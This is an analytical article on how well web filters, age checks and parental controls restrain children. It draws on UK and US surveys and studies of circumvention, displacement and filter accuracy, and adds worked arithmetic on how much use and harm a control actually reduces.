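# How well online safety controls hold against the users they are meant to restrain

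## What the controls are and the ways they can fail

Online safety controls are technical measures that keep certain people, usually children, away from particular websites, services or features. Parents set them up on phones, internet providers offer them with home broadband, and schools run them on their own networks. More recently, governments have begun to require services to check users' ages. In the United Kingdom, the child-safety duties of the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Users completed over 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the Act.

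Some filters, such as spam filters, block material their users don't want, so those users have no reason to go looking for it. Age checks and parental controls mostly restrain people who haven't agreed to them, and those people can often find the same material elsewhere. How well these controls hold therefore depends on how people respond to them, as well as on how accurately the controls block material.

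### Who switches a control on, and where it sits

*Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) sorts blocking systems by who sets the policy, what it is for, what it targets and which part of the internet does the blocking. Blocking can happen at an endpoint (the user's device or the service's own servers), in the network between them, or in a lookup service such as the domain name system, which turns a site's name into a numerical address. Where the blocking happens determines whom it affects. A block inside one provider's network affects only the people connected to that network, while a service that does its own blocking can affect its users anywhere.

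| Control | Who switches it on | Where it sits | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web filter | A parent, school, employer, internet provider or government | Network, name lookup or device | Everyone on that network or device |
| Age check | The service, often because a law requires it | The service | Every visitor who cannot or will not prove an age, adults included |
| Parental control | A parent | The child's device or account | One child |
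| Account restriction | The service by default, or a parent or user by choice | The account | Whoever is signed in to that account |

A web filter typically compares each requested address with a list and blocks any that match. On a secure connection, the full page address is encrypted, so a filter in the network cannot read it. The filter must then rely on less specific information, such as the server's numerical address, or decrypt the traffic, which weakens the connection's security. List-based filters usually allow any address not on the list, and a blocked site can move to a new one, so the list needs constant updating.

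A control can be opt-in, which means it does nothing until somebody switches it on, or compulsory, and the same equipment can serve either kind. Some internet providers offer filters that customers can switch on, and some governments order every provider to block content. Parental controls are nearly always opt-in. A device-level control can cover everything the child does on that device. An account-level control is narrower because it does not follow the child to another account or service. Makers of AI chatbots have mostly adopted account-level controls.

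### Methods of age assurance

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. The weakest is self-declaration, where the user ticks a box or types a birth date without any check. Under Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), self-declaration cannot meet the Act's standard of "highly effective" age assurance. Contract terms that merely forbid children from using the service also fall short, as do debit card checks, because under-18s may hold debit cards.

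Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet the standard. Photo-ID matching compares an identity document with an image of the user taken at the same moment. Credit card checks work because only adults can hold the cards. Open banking and mobile network checks use information a bank or phone company has about its customer. A digital identity service stores a proof of age that the user can reuse elsewhere. The other two methods estimate age from the user's face or email address.

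Facial age estimation made up 68% of the checks that users completed on the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample. Because an estimate can be wrong by a few years, Ofcom asks services to set a "challenge age" above 18 and run a second check on anyone who appears younger than that. It also asks for liveness detection, which checks whether the camera is pointed at a real person or a picture. Of the five social media services that age-gated particular content, four used facial estimation with no challenge age. Two of the four dating services had no liveness detection when Ofcom collected its data, though the dating services have since begun to tighten their checks.

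Age inference takes longer and cannot check users before they enter, because the service admits them on a declared age and then judges from their behaviour on the account whether that age is plausible. Four of the nine social media services in the sample used it as their first layer. Ofcom compared the number of users each of the four treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used the service. Some of the services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that those services had missed a significant share of their child users. Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the services' figures generally did not.

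### Four outcomes when the user is unwilling

The simplest failure is non-enforcement, where a service does not apply the check it is supposed to and users have nothing to get round. Ofcom found that 26 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK were still showing their content in June 2026 with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. About 90% of the higher-traffic services it analysed had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the low-traffic ones.

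Where a control does operate, users may defeat or avoid it and keep using the service. This is circumvention, and it includes giving a false age, borrowing an adult's credentials and using a VPN (a virtual private network, which hides the user's location by routing traffic through another place). Users may instead move to a service without the control, which is displacement, or stop the targeted activity, which is cessation and is generally what the people who imposed the control wanted.

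Facial age estimation may wrongly pass a 16-year-old as old enough without any trick by the child. The calculations below still group this use with circumvention, because it continues on a service that has the control.

Published figures often mix circumvention with displacement, and the terms are used inconsistently, even within one Ofcom document. Its glossary counts VPN use as circumvention and calls displacement "user migration". A footnote uses "bypassing" for both VPN use and moving to an unchecked site, and keeps "circumvention" for attempts to fool the check itself. A figure for "bypassing" may therefore combine people who used a VPN to stay on a site with people who moved to a different one.

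Traffic figures have a similar weakness. When British visits to a pornography site fall after it introduces age checks, some visitors may have stopped, some may have gone to another site, and some may still be visiting through a VPN that makes them appear to be abroad. Ofcom gives explanations of all three kinds for the drop it observed. It also could not separate children from adults in the traffic data, so the drop may include adults who left rather than show a passport, whom the checks were not meant to keep out.

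### Casual and determined users

The outcome depends a good deal on how determined the user is. Casual users give up, or never start, once access takes some effort, while determined users keep looking for a way through or for another site. Barnes and colleagues describe network operators who leave known ways around a block open because they assume few customers will take the trouble to use them.

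Barnes and colleagues argue that the longer a block stays in place, the more likely it is that somebody will produce an easy tool for evading it, which would let casual users get around it as well as determined ones. They cite research by Poort and others on the blocking of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, which found no lasting net effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. It also found that the effects of legal action against file sharing often fade after about six months. Measurements taken in the first weeks of a control may therefore overstate its lasting effect.

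For *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology department, BMG Research surveyed 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17. Among those who had got round an age check, 44% said that checks which were harder to get round would make them less likely to do it again, and 12% said that nothing would. These answers suggest that much of the group could be discouraged, but they are statements of intention and don't show how many would stop in practice.

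### How much use a control stops

A little arithmetic keeps the outcomes apart. Let *c* be coverage, the share of the targeted activity that takes place where the control applies. Of that covered use, let *v* be the share that continues by circumvention, *s* the share that moves elsewhere and *q* the share that stops. Every covered hour does one of the three, so

*v* + *s* + *q* = 1,

and total use falls by

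*c* × *q*.

Non-enforcement lowers *c*. So does any use that the control was never meant to reach.

Coverage is the share of activity that a control applies to, and counting compliant services can be a poor way to estimate it. The ten most popular pornography services in the UK all had age checks by June 2026, but they accounted for only about a fifth of British visitors to adult sites.

Coverage of an opt-in control also cannot exceed the share of use that comes from families who switched it on. That share can differ from uptake, which is the share of eligible families with the control on. If the children who spend the most time on a service tend to live in homes without the control, 20% of families might account for only 10% of the hours. Something like this is plausible among older teenagers. In the BMG Research survey, 22% of parents of 16- and 17-year-olds said they did not try to limit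 what their children did online, compared with 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds.

In an invented example, children spend 1,000 hours a week on a service, and families who have switched on its parental control account for 100 of those hours, so *c* is 10%. Of the 100 covered hours, 50 continue because children circumvent the control (*v* = 50%), 25 move to a rival service (*s* = 25%) and 25 stop (*q* = 25%). Total use falls by 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. The original service would lose 50 hours and might report a 5% drop, twice the real reduction.

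Even if no child in those homes ever got round the control or went elsewhere, use could fall by no more than 10%. Doubling *q* to 50% would bring the reduction to 5%, and so would doubling coverage with *q* unchanged. But making the control default-on might lower *q* while raising *c*, because families who volunteer for a control may have more compliant children than families who do not. Real reductions can be larger than in this invented example but still modest. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) found a fall of roughly 10% where US states required age checks on adult sites, with *c* at about 50% and *q* at about 20%.

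### When displacement cancels the benefit

A reduction in hours is worth less if the hours that moved went somewhere worse. Let an hour on the substitute service be *h* times as harmful as an hour was before the control. Set the original harm at 1. Afterwards the uncovered use still contributes 1 − *c*, circumvented use contributes *c* × *v*, displaced use contributes *c* × *s* × *h*, and the use that stopped contributes nothing. Harm has fallen only if

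(1 − *c*) + *cv* + *csh* < 1,

which simplifies to *v* + *sh* < 1. Since 1 equals *v* + *s* + *q*, subtracting *v* from both sides leaves *sh* < *s* + *q*, and dividing by *s* gives the break-even condition:

*h* < 1 + *q*/*s*.

Coverage affects the size of the gain or loss, but not whether the control helps or hurts. In the invented example, *q* and *s* are equal, so the control reduces total harm as long as the substitute is less than twice as harmful as what it replaces. At *h* = 3, total harm would rise by 2.5% even though total use would fall by 2.5%.

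Two sources give reason to think *h* can exceed 1. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child-protection charity, warns in *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026) that people who visit sites without age checks may be more likely to encounter harmful content there. An association of law and technology academics told Ofcom that migration can lead users to sites with pirated or illegal material. Neither source gives a figure for the difference, which is needed to apply the break-even condition.

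The condition also assumes that harm is proportional to hours and that circumvented use is exactly as harmful as before. Both assumptions may fail. The first is reasonable for lost sleep but much less so for contact from a predatory stranger, where a single message may do more harm than a month of scrolling. The second may fail because a teenager who escapes a restriction by posing as an adult may also lose the service's other protections for children's accounts. If circumvented hours in the invented example became 20% more harmful, the break-even value of *h* would drop from 2 to 1.6.

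### A share of what?

Headlines usually report the share of children who got round a control, but that figure means little unless readers know which children it is a share of. In the BMG Research survey, 39% of all children said they had got round an age check at least once. Only 78% had ever met one, so the share among those children was about half. Another 14% of all children had tried and failed, which means 53% had tried and about 74% of those had succeeded.

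The kind of check matters as much as which children a percentage covers. Most of the evasion in the survey involved self-declaration, and only 45% of children had ever encountered a more advanced check, such as a face scan or an identity document. Of the children who had got round some check, 60% had also encountered an advanced one. They make up about 23% of all children, which is a loose upper limit on the share who had got round an advanced check, not counting any whose VPN stopped the check from appearing. Of the successful evaders, 27% said they had used location-changing tools, or 10% of all children.

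Fifty-three percent of children said they had picked a website, app or game to avoid an age check or to find an easy one. This is mostly displacement, and the figure is separate from the 53% who had tried to get round a check.

In another survey cited by Ofcom, a much lower share of 13- to 17-year-olds, 5%, said they had got round a highly effective check in the past 12 months, and 16% said they knew how. The 5% need not conflict with the 39%, which covers any kind of check at any time in the child's life. Both figures depend on children admitting that they got round a check.

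The group a percentage describes can also change when another source repeats the figure. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation reported that 45% of UK pornography users had visited sites that did not comply with age verification. ISPreview, in *Survey Warns a Third of UK Adults Use VPNs to Bypass Internet* (2026), gave the same 45% as a share of adults who do not want to verify their identities. It put VPN use at 29%, which the headline reported as a third of all UK adults. The charity's own wording is safer to rely on.

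Shares of people cannot replace *v*, *s* and *q*. In the Foundation's polling, 45% had used unchecked sites, 29% had used VPNs and 47% said they were watching less. These add up to 121% because one person can do all three, whereas each covered hour has only one outcome. The gap between the share of people and the share of hours can be large when a few people account for most of the use. Suppose nine casual users each spend an hour a week on a service and one determined user spends eleven. A control that stops only the nine casual users stops 90% of the people and 45% of the hours.

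## Homes with and without web filters compared

Researchers have compared children in homes with and without web filters, mostly through surveys that ask a parent about the filter and the child about what they have seen online. American surveys from the early 2000s mostly found a benefit, while two later studies from Oxford found little or none. Some of that disagreement is probably due to how much of a child's internet use a home filter covers.

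### How a home filter makes its decision

*To Block Or Not To Block?* (Liberato, Affinito and colleagues, 2025) examined six products that parents can install: three home routers, two filtered lookup services and one computer program. All three routers filter at the name-lookup stage, but they decide what to block in different ways. The TP-Link router drops lookups for any site whose name contains a keyword the parent has entered, with a limit of 31 keywords. The Netgear router checks each name against an online database of sensitive sites. The ASUS router passes every lookup to Cloudflare for Families, an outside service that returns a dead address for sites it classes as unsuitable.

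Keyword filters catch sites with "casino" or "bet" in their names but miss those with neutral names, and database filters catch only sites that somebody has already classified. AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* (2025) explains that a filter that works on site names must allow or block a whole site, so it can't block only the adult pages on an otherwise ordinary site. Filtering material inside a large social network therefore depends on the network's own parental controls.

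A router filter stops covering a phone once it switches to mobile data or joins another network, because its requests no longer pass through the router. Filtering software on the family computer has no effect on a friend's computer. Schools have a similar gap. *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence* reports that 10% of a sample of urban American teenagers had viewed pornography in high school, in a state that requires school filters. Some state laws cover only the schools' own terminals, not students' phones.

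These routes reduce the filter's coverage without requiring the child to defeat it. Some tools, including VPNs, do defeat a filter on the home network itself. In the previous six months, 25% of British 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN, according to Ofcom figures in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*.

### What filters miss and what they block by mistake

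Liberato and colleagues tested each product on a list of the million most popular sites. A commercial classification labeled 33,368 of the sites as adult and 20,846 as gambling. The table gives the share of each category that the products blocked.

| Product | Adult | Gambling | News and media | Education and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-Link router (31 keywords) | 27.7% | 16.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
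| Netgear router, "Child" setting | 5.0% | 3.7% | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| ASUS router (Cloudflare) | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenDNS FamilyShield | 73.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DNS0.eu Kids | 70.5% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Norton Family software | 74.5% | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

Netgear's strictest setting blocked more than a quarter of news sites but only one in twenty adult sites. Its "Teen" setting is supposed to be stricter than its "Adult" setting, yet it allowed 826 of the 3,739 sites that "Adult" blocked. The TP-Link result depends on the list of keywords, which the researchers asked ChatGPT to write, and a parent's list could do better or worse.

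These percentages are of sites, not visits, so they don't directly measure exposure. A filter that blocks three-quarters of adult sites could prevent many accidental encounters, but it is much less of an obstacle to a teenager who is looking for pornography and needs only one working site. Norton Family, which blocked the most adult sites, still left about 8,500 of them open.

AV-Comparatives, a software-testing laboratory, tested six free lookup services on 1,000 adult sites in July 2025, and they blocked between 52% and 92%. None of them blocked any of 200 child-friendly sites, but that test is fairly easy to pass. One of the six, the French service dns0.eu, blocked 11% of government and law sites in tests by Liberato and colleagues. Teenagers also have reason to visit sites that weren't made for children, including those about sexual health.

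Stricter settings may not add much protection. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a test of the filters that American schools and libraries used most, found that the most restrictive settings blocked only slightly more pornography than looser ones, but also blocked a substantial amount of health information. The products have changed since then, but the Netgear result suggests that the problem persists.

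Dedicated parental control software can do better than the free lookup services. AV-Comparatives certifies products that block at least 95% of pornographic sites without blocking any child-friendly ones. Four companies submitted products for its *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026), and two met the requirements. Companies choose whether to enter, so the products on sale may be worse on average than those tested.

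### How many homes have one

SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014) records that the four largest British broadband providers agreed with the government in July 2013 to offer new customers a family filter by the end of that year. Early take-up among new customers was only 5% for BT, 8% for Sky and 4% for Virgin Media, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters*. Recombu reported that Virgin Media believed many of its engineers had skipped the filtering question during installation.

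By 2015, take-up of web filters was 6% at BT, 12% at Virgin Media, 14% at TalkTalk and between 30% and 40% at Sky, according to Ofcom figures in News Sniffer's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*. Sky turned the filter on for customers who didn't answer when asked if they wanted it, which probably explains most of its lead.

Those figures cover all customers, many of whom have no children at home. Among parents of 5- to 15-year-olds, 37% used a provider's home filter in 2017, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017). Even a perfect filter of this kind would therefore have had no effect in more than 60% of those families.

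### The 2017 study of unpleasant experiences

Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute carried out the two best-known comparisons. Their 2017 paper, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, used interviews from a 2015 Ofcom survey of 515 British 12- to 15-year-olds and their parents. Parents said whether they used their broadband provider's filter, and the adolescents reported whether they had encountered any of seven unpleasant experiences online in the past year.

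Of the 108 adolescents in homes with a filter, 24 (22%) had had at least one such experience, compared with 38 of 264 (14%) in homes without one. The difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.066). Pressure to send photos or personal information was significantly more common in filtered homes (5 of 108, compared with 3 of 264), but with seven outcomes tested, one such result is not very surprising.

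Przybylski and Nash also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For sexual content that made the adolescent uncomfortable, the data fit "no difference" about six times better than the alternative. For having any unpleasant experience, the ratio was only 1.4, which is equivocal by their thresholds.

The researchers had expected filters to work less well for adolescents who knew how to switch them off, but found no evidence that they did. Among adolescents who didn't know how, 22% in filtered homes and 13% in unfiltered homes reported an unpleasant experience. Among those who did, 25% reported one in both kinds of home. Only 12 adolescents in filtered homes knew how to switch filters off, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

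The larger group, adolescents who didn't know how to disable a filter, is more informative. If circumvention were hiding a real benefit, the benefit should have appeared in this group, and it did not. This is some evidence that circumvention was not the main reason for the null result, although these adolescents could still borrow a friend's phone.

The study is a weak test of filters for other reasons too. A website filter does little to prevent five of the seven experiences, including impersonation, fraud and contact from strangers. Only ten adolescents in the comparison reported uncomfortable sexual content, five in each kind of home. 123 parents, 24% of the total, didn't know whether they used a filter.

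### The 2018 study of sexual material

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash measured an outcome closer to what filters are meant to prevent. They first used data from a 2010 European survey, with 13,176 usable pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16. Among children in filtered homes, 16.5% had seen some kind of sexual image online in the past year, compared with 23.2% in unfiltered homes.

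To judge whether the difference mattered in practice, they borrowed a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. For filters, it is the number of households that must filter for one fewer adolescent to see the material:

households needed = 1 / (risk without a filter − risk with a filter).

For images of nudity, the risks were 17.3% and 11.6%, a difference of 5.7 percentage points, and 1 / 0.057 is about 17 households. For violent pornography, the risks were 3.7% and 2.4%, which gives 77 households. These are the ends of the published range. For seeing any of the four kinds of image in the survey, the figure was 15 households.

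In relative terms, exposure was about a third lower in filtered homes for all four kinds of content. The number of households that would need a filter to protect one child is much higher for violent pornography than for nudity because fewer children saw violent pornography in the first place. Przybylski and Nash treated any number above 10 as a sign that the effect was too weak to matter in practice. No filter could have met that standard for violent pornography in this sample, because even a perfect one would have been needed in 27 households to protect one child.

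The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography* (2018) attributed more than 99.5% of whether a young person saw sexual material to factors other than filtering. That figure refers to statistical variance and is easy to misread, since the same data show a reduction of nearly 30% in the share of children who saw any such material.

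A more serious problem is that the analysis did not adjust for age. Filter use fell from 28.7% of homes with an 11-year-old to 14.7% of homes with a 16-year-old, while exposure to sexual material rose from 7.5% to 35.4%. Homes with filters therefore tended to have younger children, who see less of this material anyway. If the sample had equal numbers at each age, this alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the observed 6.7 points leaves roughly 3.6, which means about 28 households would need a filter to protect one adolescent. This correction is rough and does not account for other differences between the families.

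The second half of the paper reported a new survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their caregivers. Przybylski and Nash preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Almost half of the caregivers said they used filters from their broadband or mobile provider. In the previous six months, 39.4% of adolescents in filtered homes had seen sexual material, compared with 39.1% in unfiltered homes. Exposure to violent pornography was more common in filtered homes, at 13.6% compared with 7.0%.

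The survey's conclusion that filters were "entirely ineffective" seems too strong. The standard 95% confidence interval from its published counts runs from about 6 points less exposure in filtered homes to about 6.5 points more. That is good evidence against a 10-point benefit, which the 10-household standard requires, but it can't rule out the 3.6-point benefit that remains in the European data after the rough age correction. The questions were also broad enough to include some films, music videos and health information that a filter may be right to allow.

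### The American surveys that favour filters

Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2003) found that filtering and blocking software was associated with a "modest reduction" in young people's unwanted exposure to sexual material. Przybylski and Nash cited this study as finding no relationship, which doesn't match the 2003 abstract.

The same research group ran a larger set of analyses on a 2005 telephone survey of 10- to 17-year-olds. Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2007), in *Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample*, compared 1,422 young people and adjusted for age, sex and several dozen other characteristics. Those with filtering, blocking or monitoring software on their usual computer had 40% lower odds of unwanted exposure. They also had 40% lower odds of wanted exposure, meaning that they had sought out pornography on purpose. (The odds here are the number of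 exposed young people divided by the number with no exposure.)

The result for wanted exposure is surprising if filters mainly prevent accidental exposure, and it depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Calculated from the published percentages, the share who had deliberately viewed pornography was about 14% among young people with the software and 15% among those without it. Such a small gap before adjustment is weak evidence that filters restrain teenagers who want to get past them.

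*Associations Between Blocking, Monitoring, and Filtering Software on the Home Computer* (Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2009) used 800 households from the same survey and counted only unwanted exposure on the home computer. Among young people with filtering, blocking or monitoring software, 25% had such exposure, compared with 43% of those with no preventive software. After adjustment, the odds of exposure were 65% lower for those with the software. The software had no significant effect among 16- and 17-year-olds.

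The benefit looked larger when the researchers counted only exposure on the computer that had the software. This would fit with filters working where they are installed and children seeing other material elsewhere, though the two analyses also used different samples and comparison groups. Wolak and colleagues found that young people who went online at friends' homes had 80% higher odds of wanted exposure.

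The later British results may also have been worse partly because filters covered less of young people's internet use. Only 16% of the young people in the 2005 survey had internet access on a mobile phone, so a filter on the main family computer could have covered most of their use at home. A similar filter in 2018 would have covered much less. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### What a comparison of homes cannot settle

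Families decide for themselves whether to filter, and their reasons can bias the comparison in either direction. Parents of younger children are more likely to filter, which makes filters look better than they are. Other parents may install a filter after something has gone wrong, which would make filters look useless or even harmful. The UK government's *Parental Media Literacy* lists previous negative experiences among the influences on parents' use of controls, and this could account for the higher rate of violent pornography in filtered British homes. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show whether the filter or the bad experience came first.

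Parents' mistakes about whether they have a filter also pull the measured difference towards zero. Suppose that half of homes have a filter, and that it cuts exposure from 40% to 30%. If a fifth of parents in each group misreport whether they have one, measured exposure will be 38% in homes reported as unfiltered and 32% in those reported as filtered, so a 10-point benefit will look like 6 points. Children may also hide what they have seen, perhaps more often in strict homes, which would make filters look more effective than they are.

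Even an accurate null result would not show why the filter made no difference. The filter may have missed the site, or the child may have turned the filter off, used mobile data, or looked at a friend's screen. A child asked about having seen sexual images would answer "yes" in every case. The remedy depends on the cause. Better site lists would help if the filter missed the site, and stronger tamper protection would help if the child got around it, but neither would affect what a child sees on somebody else's phone.

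### The randomised trial that exists

Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials in both papers. If researchers assigned filters at random, filtered and unfiltered homes would start out alike in the children's ages, the parents' attitudes and earlier bad experiences. The broadband provider could confirm whether each filter was on. Researchers would also need to record where each exposure took place, to separate circumvention from other routes. Detecting a fall from 39% to about 35% would take nearly 3,000 adolescents in each group under the usual statistical standards, and more if some families ignored their assignment.

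No trial seems to have compared what children see in homes with and without filters, but one in Chile tested offering parents help with parental control software. *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use* (Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2020) covers 7,707 low-income families whose children had received free laptops and internet access from a government programme. For 14 weeks, some parents received text messages offering help to install the controls built into Windows 8, some received a weekly figure for how much data their child had used, and some received both. A control group received a general reminder about good computer use.

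The offer of help had no significant effect on children's internet use. About 15% of parents accepted it, and use in those families did not change significantly in the days after they installed the software. The weekly figures on data use did reduce internet use, by 6 to 10%.

The trial mostly shows how hard it is to get parents to adopt an opt-in control. With 15% take-up, even a 20% reduction among the families who installed the software would lower average use across the whole group by only 3%, which the trial could easily have missed. Gallego and colleagues also measured use in megabytes and could not observe what the children were looking at, so their measure might not have changed if a filter had led children to watch cartoons instead of pornography.

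## What children say about getting round age checks

A service applies its age check to every visitor, so the check doesn't depend on parents the way a home filter does. Most of the evidence on how children respond comes from asking them. Most published figures for the share who get round a check range from about 5% to 39%, largely because the surveys asked different questions.

### How children got round checks

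BMG Research carried out the fullest survey, for the UK's technology department, in the second half of May 2026, ten months after the child-safety duties took effect. Overall, 39% of the children surveyed said they had ever got round an age check. The share was 28% among 11- and 12-year-olds and 43% among older children.

The most common method was pretending to be someone else, which ranged from typing a false birth date to borrowing an identity document. Of the children who had got round an age check, 63% had done this (24% of all children), 27% had used location-changing tools, and 22% had done something else. Most users of each method called it easy, from 61% for "something else" to 71% for pretending.

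The evidence that most of this evasion involved self-declaration is partly indirect. Among children who had got round age checks, 73% had encountered a tick box and 71% a request for their birth date, compared with 37% for a face scan and 24% for a request for an identity document. These figures cover the checks the children had encountered, which may differ from the ones they got round.

The children's accounts of how they pretended to be older are more direct. Among those who had pretended, 45% mentioned a false birth date, 11% a parent's or relative's identification, 5% somebody else's, and 6% an altered image or disguise. If those shares hold for everyone who pretended, about 11% of all children had given a false birth date, and roughly 5% had used someone else's identification, an altered image or a disguise. Both estimates are rough because about a third of the children who pretended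 fall into none of these groups.

Among children who used tools to change their apparent location, 35% were trying to reach adult content, such as pornography or violent material, the last time they did so. The figure was 20% among children who pretended to be someone else, whose most common goal was to use a social media platform they were too young for (41%).

The survey found that 53% of children had picked a service to avoid an age check or to find an easy one, but this probably overstates how far checks push children to other services. Of the children who had chosen a service because it had no check, 52% wanted online games, 32% wanted to shop and 21% wanted adult content (about 8% of all children). Many of the services they chose may have had no reason to check ages.

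Even a check that nobody could get round would have limited effect on some kinds of exposure. Among children who had got round checks and had seen explicit sexual content in the previous three months, 35% had seen it only after getting round a check. Most of the others had seen it without getting round one, or both ways.

### Why the figures run from 5% to 39%

The next-highest figure comes from *The Online Safety Act*, a May 2026 report by Internet Matters, a British not-for-profit that advises families on online safety. Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in September 2025, and 32% said they had got round an age restriction in the previous two months. To do so, 13% had entered a false birth date, 9% had used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device, 7% a VPN, 6% someone else's identity document and 3% a photo to pass a face scan.

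Two Ofcom figures of 5% are easy to confuse. One, given earlier, is for 13- to 17-year-olds who had got round a highly effective check. The other comes from a March 2026 survey of 2,167 children aged 11 to 17, and is the share who had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people.

The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group with an interest in the result, published an even lower figure. It commissioned YouGov to survey 2,558 children and reported that about 1% had used a VPN to reach content for people older than them. That figure covers only one use of VPNs; 5% had used one for some kind of circumvention, which could include getting round parental controls or school blocks.

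| Survey | What the child had done | Ages | Period | Type of check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | Got round an age check | 11–17 | Ever | Any, including tick boxes | 39% |
| Internet Matters | Used any listed way past an age restriction | 9–16 | 2 months | Any, including birth dates | 32% |
| BMG Research | Used location-changing tools to pass a check | 11–17 | Ever | Any | 10% |
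| Internet Matters | Used a VPN to pass an age restriction | 9–16 | 2 months | Any | 7% |
| Ofcom | Used a VPN to reach content or features for older people | 11–17 | 6 months | Any | 5% |
| Ofcom | Got round a highly effective check | 13–17 | 12 months | Card, photo ID or face scan | 5% |
| VPN Trust Initiative | Used a VPN to reach content for older people | 11–17 | 12 months | Any | About 1% |

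The type of check makes the biggest difference. Within BMG Research's survey alone, 39% of children had got round some check, but only about 5% had used a borrowed document or an altered appearance, the methods a strong check would require. That is close to Ofcom's 5% for highly effective checks, although Ofcom's figure covers one year and leaves out the youngest children. The summary of Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) gives the same 5% for "age gates" in general, so it appears to contradict the 39%.

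The share of children who had got round a restriction in two months (32%) is surprisingly close to the share of a slightly older group who had ever done so (39%). Some children presumably do it often, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. Internet Matters gave children a list of methods, while BMG Research first asked whether they had ever succeeded in getting round a check. A child who had used a brother's tablet would recognise "someone else's device" on a list, but might not think of it as getting round an age check.

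The two surveys with the highest figures give fairly similar shares for evasion that involves changing location. In the Internet Matters survey, 32% of children had got round checks and 7% had used a VPN to do so, which is about 22% of evaders. In BMG Research's survey, 27% of evaders had used location tools. Ofcom's report on age assurance misquotes the Internet Matters result as 7% of the children who had bypassed checks, when it is 7% of all the children surveyed.

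### Whether a false birth date counts

The companies that sell age checks object to counting false birth dates as a failure of their product. Their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a birth-date box provides no age assurance and is what its members' systems are meant to replace. It calls the use of borrowed logins and devices "collusion", comparable to an adult buying age-restricted goods for a minor. An executive at Verifymy, which sells age checks, made a similar point about birth dates in Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement*. Both have a commercial interest in the argument, since the remedy it suggests is to buy stronger checks.

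The association is right on the narrower point that the share of children who typed a false birth date (13%) doesn't show how often face scans fail. It also points out that the accounts of children disguising their faces, which attracted the most attention, came from the focus groups and not the survey. The web page for Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* mixes the two sources by giving facial disguise as an example of how the 32% got round age checks.

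When a child gets into a service by entering a false birth date, that is non-enforcement if the law required a stronger check, and circumvention of the service's only control if the law allowed a birth-date box. Either way, the age limit didn't keep the child out, and a parent or regulator who wants to know how well age limits work has to count it.

Asking for a birth date is also still the main barrier on some of the services children use most. Internet Matters reports in *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) that 33% of 9- to 12-year-olds use TikTok, 24% use Snapchat and 23% use Instagram, all of which have a minimum age of 13. The Online Safety Act doesn't require services to set a minimum age, or to enforce one with a highly effective check.

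Stronger technology would not eliminate the "collusion" either, because a borrowed login or document belongs to a real adult and can defeat a good check. At least 9% of children in the Internet Matters survey had borrowed a login, device or identity document, and the share could be as high as 23% if no child had borrowed more than one. The association recommends repeat checks and monitoring of account activity, which seem likely to help, but it gives no figures for how much.

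### The part parents play

In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents said they had actively helped their child get past an age check, and another 9% said they had allowed it or ignored it. Parents in the focus groups described helping when they knew the activity and thought it safe, such as a game they had played themselves. When parents help, the check has to restrain them as well as the child, and they can present a real adult's face and documents.

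BMG Research found a much lower figure for parental help. Only 10% of children who had got round checks, or about 4% of all children, said they had learned how from a parent, while 59% said they had learned from friends or others their own age. The questions differ, though, and this one would not count a parent who completed a face scan for a child without teaching the child anything. Parents may also be more willing to admit helping than children are to report it.

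In the BMG Research survey, 39% of children said they had got round an age check, but only a quarter of parents said their child had. When the researchers matched parents' answers with their children's, 14% of parents were unaware that their child had succeeded. The figure was 24% where the child had set up a VPN alone.

Parents are more involved in children's use of VPNs than in evasion itself. Of children who currently used a VPN, 43% said a parent paid for it, and 22% of all child VPN users had a parent's help setting it up. Most of these parents were probably thinking of privacy or foreign television, but a VPN can still get a child past an age check.

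### What might stop them

BMG Research asked children who had got round age checks what would make them less likely to do it again. Harder checks were the most common answer (44%), followed by the threat of a permanent account ban (40%) and a message to their parents if they tried (39%). A better understanding of the risks and fear of trouble with parents each got 36%. BMG Research describes the top three as the choice of "a large majority", but fewer than half of the children chose each one.

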